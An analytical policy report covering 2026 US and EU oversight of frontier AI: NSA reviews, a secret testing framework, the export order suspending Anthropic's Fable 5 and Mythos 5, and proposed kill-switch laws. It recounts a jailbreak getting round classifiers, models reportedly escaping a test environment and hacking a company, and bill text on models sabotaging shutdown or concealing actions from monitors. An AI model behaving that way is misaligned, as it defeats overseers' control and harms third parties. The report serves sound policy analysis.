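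To deal with the large number of newly found flaws, the order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop groups from unknowingly scanning the same software, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. That could prevent cases like the 18 Glasswing flaws that software makers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

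But the shortage of people to write patches is a bigger problem than duplicated searches for flaws. The order's only grant provision covers applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws, which would add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

Other provisions are better targeted. They required CISA to issue new directives on protecting federal systems, and about a week later it set three-day deadlines for fixing the worst flaws. CISA also had to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These organisations were not part of Project Glasswing or the April meeting at the Treasury.

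### One model's path to release

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a developer's own tests find that a new model can take over most practice networks. The order sets only one of the durations below, the 30-day maximum.

| Day | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer sees the test results and asks whether the model is covered | Asking is voluntary |
| 0–10 | The NSA runs the classified benchmark, and its director decides that the model is covered | No time limit for the decision |
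| 10–40 | Government staff test the model, and officials and the developer agree on a list of partners | Access for up to 30 days |
| 40 | The developer gives the model to the partners | Joint choice of partners |
| 40–70 | Partners search their software for flaws and fix them | No minimum or maximum |
| 70 | The developer releases the model to everyone | No approval needed |

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners. Many news reports wrongly said they were counted back from the public release. In this example, the government therefore gets the model 60 days before the public. The text is unclear about which date to count back from if a developer skips the partner stage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, sees the order as a response to a new industry norm of giving vetted users access first, which would explain why the drafters did not address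 that case.

Such a process probably would not have delayed Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using the model widely for 42 days before the company gave it to partners. If Anthropic had gone to the government in the first week, a ten-day decision and a full 30 days of access would have fitted almost exactly into that time. A false alarm therefore takes up little more than staff time if the developer starts early, but a developer that waits until its product is ready could lose more than a month of sales.

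The framework has a weak point at day 40, when officials can ask a developer to wait but cannot require it. If the NSA had found by then that the model could break into power stations, most companies would probably agree to wait, but officials would need authority from elsewhere in the law to compel one that refused.

The order has two other gaps. First, the model that the developer releases on day 70 may not be the one that the NSA tested on day 5. A later version of Mythos Preview did much better in AISI's tests than the first, and the order does not require a second test after such a change. Second, the 30-day period is tied to a release. OpenAI's alarm over Astra in August came while the model was still in development and may not have had a release date. A developer can ask about a model at that stage, but it doesn't have to.

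The shelved draft's 90 days would have helped defenders more than the order's 30. Defenders needed roughly 57 days to fix a serious flaw and install the patch, so 90 days would have left them about a month to find the flaws, while 30 days is too short even for the repair. The partner stage partly makes up for the order's shorter period, if the developer allows enough time for it.

On the other hand, 90 days is a long time in this industry. GPT-5.5 had roughly matched the first version of Mythos Preview within 23 days. A company that waited three months while a rival did not would lose customers, and the public would be no safer. Because the scheme is voluntary, a long wait would also discourage companies from joining. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 days of access did twice as much good per model as 30 days, but only 40% of developers accepted 90 days while 90% accepted 30. The shorter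 period would then do slightly more good overall (0.9 against 0.8). A binding law would change this result because developers could not opt out.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many people had expected to be able to read the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

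The next day officials went through the framework with more than ten companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them. Companies that were not invited learned nothing about the framework's contents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

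One part of the framework did leak. Officials told the companies that the testing would not cover open-weight models, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A practical argument for this exclusion is that most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. But nobody can recall open-weight models after release, so testing them beforehand would be more valuable than testing any others. An American company could apparently publish the weights of a dangerous model without going through the process.

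Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask what standards it used to judge models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a model as a security risk, and described the result as a system of "soft compliance". It was also unclear which official a company should contact. 高 said that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together, with no one official in charge.

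"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean several things, such as using a model on the company's servers, running a copy inside the government, or testing the security of classified networks. Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, links the remark both to the testing programme and to the agency's wish to buy and use better AI. Kosiba did not name any company or confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model.

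Those two purposes can conflict, because a spy agency that learns of a flaw in common software can either have it fixed or keep it secret and use it. The NSA was already trying out Mythos to protect US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. The NSA's director now decides which models count as dangerous, and the agency advises the clearinghouse that decides which flaws take priority. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has held back a flaw found through this programme, but outsiders could not tell if it had. Security specialists raised the same worry about the EU's reporting platform.

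The framework was still unpublished by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and little more became public in October. Outsiders did not know whether the programme had started, where the threshold was, whether any model had passed it, which companies were taking part or who the trusted partners were.

In early December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei names no models and gives no dates, so some of these cases may already have been public, such as the two Anthropic models in June. If the report is right, the process worked more like the licensing system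 that the order disclaims than like a voluntary one.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If developers could see the benchmark, they could train their models to do badly on it while still doing well on other hacking tasks. The questions could also end up in training data by accident and inflate the scores. The tasks might give attackers ideas, and the threshold is sensitive because attackers could use it to guess which attacks the NSA thinks US networks could not withstand.

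These reasons apply to the test and to individual results, but hardly to the procedure. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of days the NSA has to reach a decision, the confidentiality rules, or the qualifications of a trusted partner. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) distinguishes what the government classified from what it merely declined to publish. Withholding the unclassified material is much harder to justify.

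The International Health Regulations, by contrast, make the criteria public and keep the reports confidential. Governments know their duties in advance, and outsiders can judge afterwards whether they met them. Under the US framework, a developer has to ask whether it is covered, and one without an invitation might not know how to ask. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

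A classified finding that a model can take over a corporate network also does little to help the people who run such networks. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after the announcement, and any bank supervisor in the world could read them. The order provides for sharing NSA assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention banks, utilities or foreign authorities.

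The position was no clearer for allies. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. Britain could manage without an answer for a while because it had its own arrangements with developers. Its signals intelligence agency had access to Mythos through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Most other countries had no testing body with that kind of access.

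Secrecy also hides mistakes in setting the threshold. If it is too low, the NSA will delay harmless models, and if it is too high, the agency will let dangerous ones be released without delay. Outsiders can't estimate either error without knowing how many models the agency tested and how many it flagged. The government could publish those numbers, and the average time a decision took, without naming any models. US intelligence agencies already publish similar yearly counts for some kinds of surveillance order.

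Secrecy also damages trust, as WHO found when it withheld the names of its H1N1 Emergency Committee. In this case, three companies commented on a draft of the rules for their own products, and the public cannot read either the draft or the final version. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* includes a complaint that, judging by leaks, the framework omits many of the core concerns about AI safety. Nobody outside the process can check whether the complaint is fair.

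On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposed two changes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Its main objection is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. One change would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that the government funds under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision.

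This would keep the benchmark secret and add a second opinion. But the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department funds several of them, and the NSA is part of that department, so an assessor might hesitate to tell a sponsor that its threshold was wrong. An assessor that needed ten days with each model would also use up a third of the access period, unless it worked alongside the NSA or checked only the benchmark and a sample of past decisions.

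The other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, agreed with the NSA and CISA and based on what an organisation does. This would cost little and would not reveal anything about any model. A water company or a regional bank could find out whether it qualifies before the next capability jump, and officials and developers would find it harder to put their friends on the list. The government could adopt the proposal without amending the order.

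## The order that took two models offline and the staged release of GPT-5.6, June and July 2026

The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline three days after their release. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old at the time, and agencies were still designing its voluntary review. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, because the government asked it to.

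Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety.

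Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

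| Date in 2026 (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
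| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets certain US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has given GPT-5.6 a "green light" |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,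 so it shut off both models for everyone.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because its users could be limited to a list. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions but kept the option of reimposing them. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models.

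### Is using a model an export?

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. The legal basis became public when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which control the sale and transfer abroad of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. A company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

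The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick cited two provisions. One covers use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The first fits the order badly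 because Lutnick barred every foreigner, including people in allied countries, and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely is an export. A Fable 5 user sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, while the model's weights stay where they are. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay points out that under a 2016 Commerce rule, merely potential access does not count as one. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

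Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained about it. But it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly than object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

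Rozenshtein suggests the government would do better to argue that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build an attack tool. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

Lawyers disagreed about the strength of the government's legal case. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter leaked, found the legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". No court ruled on the question. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web (2026)), but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next developer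 would have to decide whether to fight it in court while its product is offline.

### Two accounts of one Friday

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to do so.

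Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

The outside evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good".

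Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic is an interested party, and it also gave Moussouris the report, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

In its first account, on 12 June, Anthropic said only that the model had identified flaws. On 30 June it added that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The omission matters little if much weaker models can write the same code, but it is a good reason for a supervisor not to rely on a developer's first description of an incident.

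The experts' verdict also covers only part of what officials may have known. Nobody has published what the other five companies told the government. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that were to receive Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

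Officials had also heard alarming accounts of what the model could do. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, an online commentary, quotes an account attributed to *The Economist* of an exercise in which Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him this. The commentary warns against getting carried away by the story, and such exercises are meant to involve breaking into systems, but someone who had just heard it might well react strongly to news of any jailbreak.

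None of these concerns fully explains the order. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a reason to withdraw Fable 5, but not Mythos 5, whose users were supposed to have access to its hacking skills. Doubts about Anthropic's partners are a reason to restrict Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. That reason applies to both models, but it applied equally on 9 June, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times without objection. Each reason also implies a different condition for lifting the order, and Lutnick did not set one in his letter.

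Anthropic did not withdraw the two models when asked. Both were still running when the letter arrived, almost three hours after the 2:30 p.m. deadline. It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, because nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. By 30 June, the company had a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, Anthropic made a serious mistake, even if it was right about the jailbreak, because pausing for a weekend would have hurt it much less than 18 days offline.

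The safeguards may also have been better than the order implied. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published its results. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as a failure.

### GPT-5.6: a request before release

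OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* quotes a source who said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios calls this the first such request before a release, but that may be wrong, because Kevin Hassett claimed in April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back Mythos Preview until officials were ready.

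The comparison with Mythos was fair. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the strongest of three versions, as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on two browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below the company's Critical threshold.

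The government was therefore reacting to a level of ability that another company had reached 11 weeks earlier, not to a capability jump. That was reasonable, because a second model with a dangerous ability can do as much harm as the first. Also holding back Terra during the preview is harder to justify, because OpenAI described this cheaper version as competitive with GPT-5.5, which the public already had.

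Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who received the model. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which sounds like giving notice. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the government had to clear customers first, which amounts to a veto.

CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. After Axios reported the "green light", a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

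| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Legal force | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | Everyone outside a small group of partners |
| Length | 18 days from the order to its lifting; 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | 13 days from preview to public release |
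| How it ended | A letter with conditions, which Commerce can reverse | A reported approval that the White House denies giving |

The two restrictions lasted for similar periods, but the second did much less damage because nobody had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet and selected defenders could use it from the first day. Altman had told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks after the preview, and OpenAI met that schedule.

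### What the shutdown cost, and the case for a fast stop

Defenders outside the United States lost the most. Forrest's *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently extended Mythos to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had just been offered access after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. The order also shut out AI safety institutes in allied countries, which could have helped judge the jailbreak. The first relief, on 26 June, covered only American organisations.

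Some claims of harm to customers are less convincing. Legion told the court that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*), but it had been able to use the model for only three days, and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout. A longer-lasting harm is that the new classifier wrongly blocks more routine coding and debugging than the old one did.

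If the experts were right about the jailbreak, the order achieved little to offset these drawbacks, because an attacker could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. In the rule for acting under uncertainty, B would then have been close to zero.

But officials did not know this on Friday evening. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. A serious jailbreak can spread online within hours, and Anthropic showed that a developer can switch off a model on its own servers in less than five hours.

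This argument supports the shutdown much better for the first weekend than for the following two weeks. Suppose that each day offline brings a net loss of 1 if the alarm is false and a net gain of 20 if it is real. Stopping the model is then worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Officials who put that probability at 20% on Friday evening would be right to stop the model, since they would expect a gain of 3.2 a day. If reports from Moussouris and others lowered their estimate to 2% by Monday, each further day offline would bring an expected loss of about 0.6.

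Lutnick's order had no expiry date, so nothing in it required officials to repeat this calculation. WHO's temporary recommendations expire automatically, and a stop based on one afternoon's evidence should probably expire within days.

The deadline was also hard to defend. Google's Project Zero gives a software maker seven days to fix a flaw that criminals are already using, while Anthropic had 90 minutes to deal with one that nobody was known to have misused. A short deadline for pausing access might be reasonable, but only if officials explain the danger.

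Critics also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. OpenAI had a comparable public model, GPT-5.5, and received no letter. However, the alarm came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to hurt it. The government also restricted a rival's model within two weeks. Revenge therefore seems a less likely explanation than real fear of the model, made worse by the government's bad relations with Anthropic.

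Whatever the motive for the order, developers could conclude that being open about risks will be held against them. Anthropic had publicized its model's hacking skills, told officials about its launch plans and let government testers examine the safeguards, and it received the harshest treatment. South Africa had a similar experience when it reported the Omicron variant. Amazon also suffered after reporting a danger. Its cloud customers lost the model too, and some of its engineers joked that the company had "snitched". After this, a company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model may tell only the partner.

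Anthropic's main proposal for avoiding a repeat is a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work is needed to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first point, because existing models could do the same things. A scale like this could become the basis for a trigger. A low score could lead to a confidential report and a high score to a short suspension. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so someone else should set the scores at which the government acts.

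### Did voluntary review become licensing?

The day after the order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, develops this argument. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the export order implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI then accepted a limit it disliked, and the "green light" made government approval part of the release. The White House answers that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

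In Anthropic's case, Lutnick imposed a literal licence requirement and included instructions for applying, so "de facto" is too weak a description. The no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 did not apply to export controls.

Whether OpenAI was subject to licensing depends on whether it could have refused, and several facts suggest that it could not have done so safely. An official had told Axios in mid-June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Lutnick spoke to Altman two days before the preview and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI had also just seen the government issue an export order within hours when Anthropic left its models running.

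Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not coerced. It had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so it did not start cooperating out of fear. It also had a commercial reason to comply, as it described the preview as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. No public evidence shows that anybody threatened the company.

On balance, the charge is fair for the strongest American models in those two months, because a developer that said no risked an immediate ban and had no quick way to appeal. Two cases are too few to show a settled system, though the December report that the NSA had slowed or turned back several models suggests that the practice continued. If a developer had released a model against official advice and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that review is voluntary, but no such case is publicly known.

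The arrangement also lacked the safeguards of an ordinary licensing system, in which applicants usually know what standard to meet, who decides and how to challenge a refusal. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). The questions included what would lead Commerce to lift the order, who would decide, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so it did not object to government control in principle. Congress later took up bills to create such a power.

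Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but by the end of June he was unhappy about where it was leading. After the request to OpenAI, he recalled that Trump had promised to win a global AI race by being pro-innovation, and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Axios adds that American laboratories could be slowed by limits their Chinese rivals do not face, and cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up on cybersecurity.

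AISI's test results are less alarming. They showed a lead of 4 to 7 months over open-weight models, and a 13-day delay uses up 6% to 11% of that. The delay also affects only the release, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one. Sacks's warning would be more convincing if each review took months, or if uncertainty about the rules discouraged investment. One investor told Axios that the government's involvement was "hugely bearish" for AI companies.

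Waiting two weeks is worthwhile if the tests find something dangerous. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has explained what changed in GPT-5.6 before its release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found anything dangerous.

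## Laws and proposals for emergency powers over AI models, July to December 2026

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June because Congress had never passed a law for suspending a dangerous AI model. Over the next six months, members of Congress drafted several such bills, and the European Union gained the power to enforce such a law that it already had.

### The European Commission's powers

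The EU's AI Act sets out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in Articles 90 to 93. They run roughly in this order:

1. The panel of independent scientists sends the Commission's AI Office an alert, with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. The Commission demands documents and other information from the developer.
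3. The AI Office evaluates the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so. They can demand access to the model itself, including its source code.
4. The Commission requires the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can start without an alert. It can also hold talks with the developer before taking a formal step. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A developer that refuses information, access or a required measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

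These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, after the release of Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra came out a month later, and OpenAI had rated it Critical for hacking, so it was an obvious candidate for at least a request for information. The Commission does not appear to have used any of them on a 2026 model by early December, although it could have sent a request without announcing it.

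A new ability can trigger this process, because the panel may act on suspicion even if nobody has been harmed. But the four articles set no deadline for any step and do not provide for suspending a model temporarily while the AI Office tests it. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article does not attach that condition to restricting or withdrawing a model. In an emergency, the Commission could argue that it may restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation, and the developer would probably challenge this in court. The Commission also cannot withdraw a model that is not yet on the European market, so it would usually act after release.

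### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers a company that meets three conditions:

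- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year.

A developer that only publishes its weights for download may not meet the second condition, although its models are the hardest to switch off.

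Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is any of the following when it happens outside structured testing:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
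- The model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown, after determining that such an incident has occurred. The Secretary acts through the director of CISA and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can and confirm that it has obeyed the order. The department then checks that the company has complied and reports to Congress.

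A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force during the review. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The penalty can be $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

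The list of incidents does not include abilities. If a developer found that its new model could break into most corporate networks, Homeland Security could do nothing under this bill until the model misbehaved or caused serious harm. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps when there is a "credible risk", such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. But the Secretary could order those steps only after an incident.

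The sponsors nevertheless present the bill as an answer to the events of June. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's two models. Their bill would probably not have helped, because researchers had found the jailbreak, nobody was known to have suffered harm, and the model had done what its users asked.

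A determined official could call a jailbreak a loss of control because the developer did not intend the model to pursue an attacker's goal. The bill's definition would then cover almost every successful jailbreak and many ordinary mistakes. The bill covers too few dangerous abilities, and may therefore also cover far too much minor misbehaviour. The exception for structured testing also leaves it unclear whether the definition includes an escape that begins during a test, even though such an escape prompted the bill.

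### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill on the same day. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) traces the bill to an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI had opposed that draft as it stood, but said a version with somewhat stronger federal powers and less interference with state laws would be an excellent first step.

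The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk, foreseeable and material, that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

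A dangerous new ability could be enough, because nobody has to have been hurt. The words "foreseeable and material" also do not require the harm to be more likely than not. This wording suits the rule for acting under uncertainty much better than the US banking regulators' proposed test, which counts a weakness only if harm is likely.

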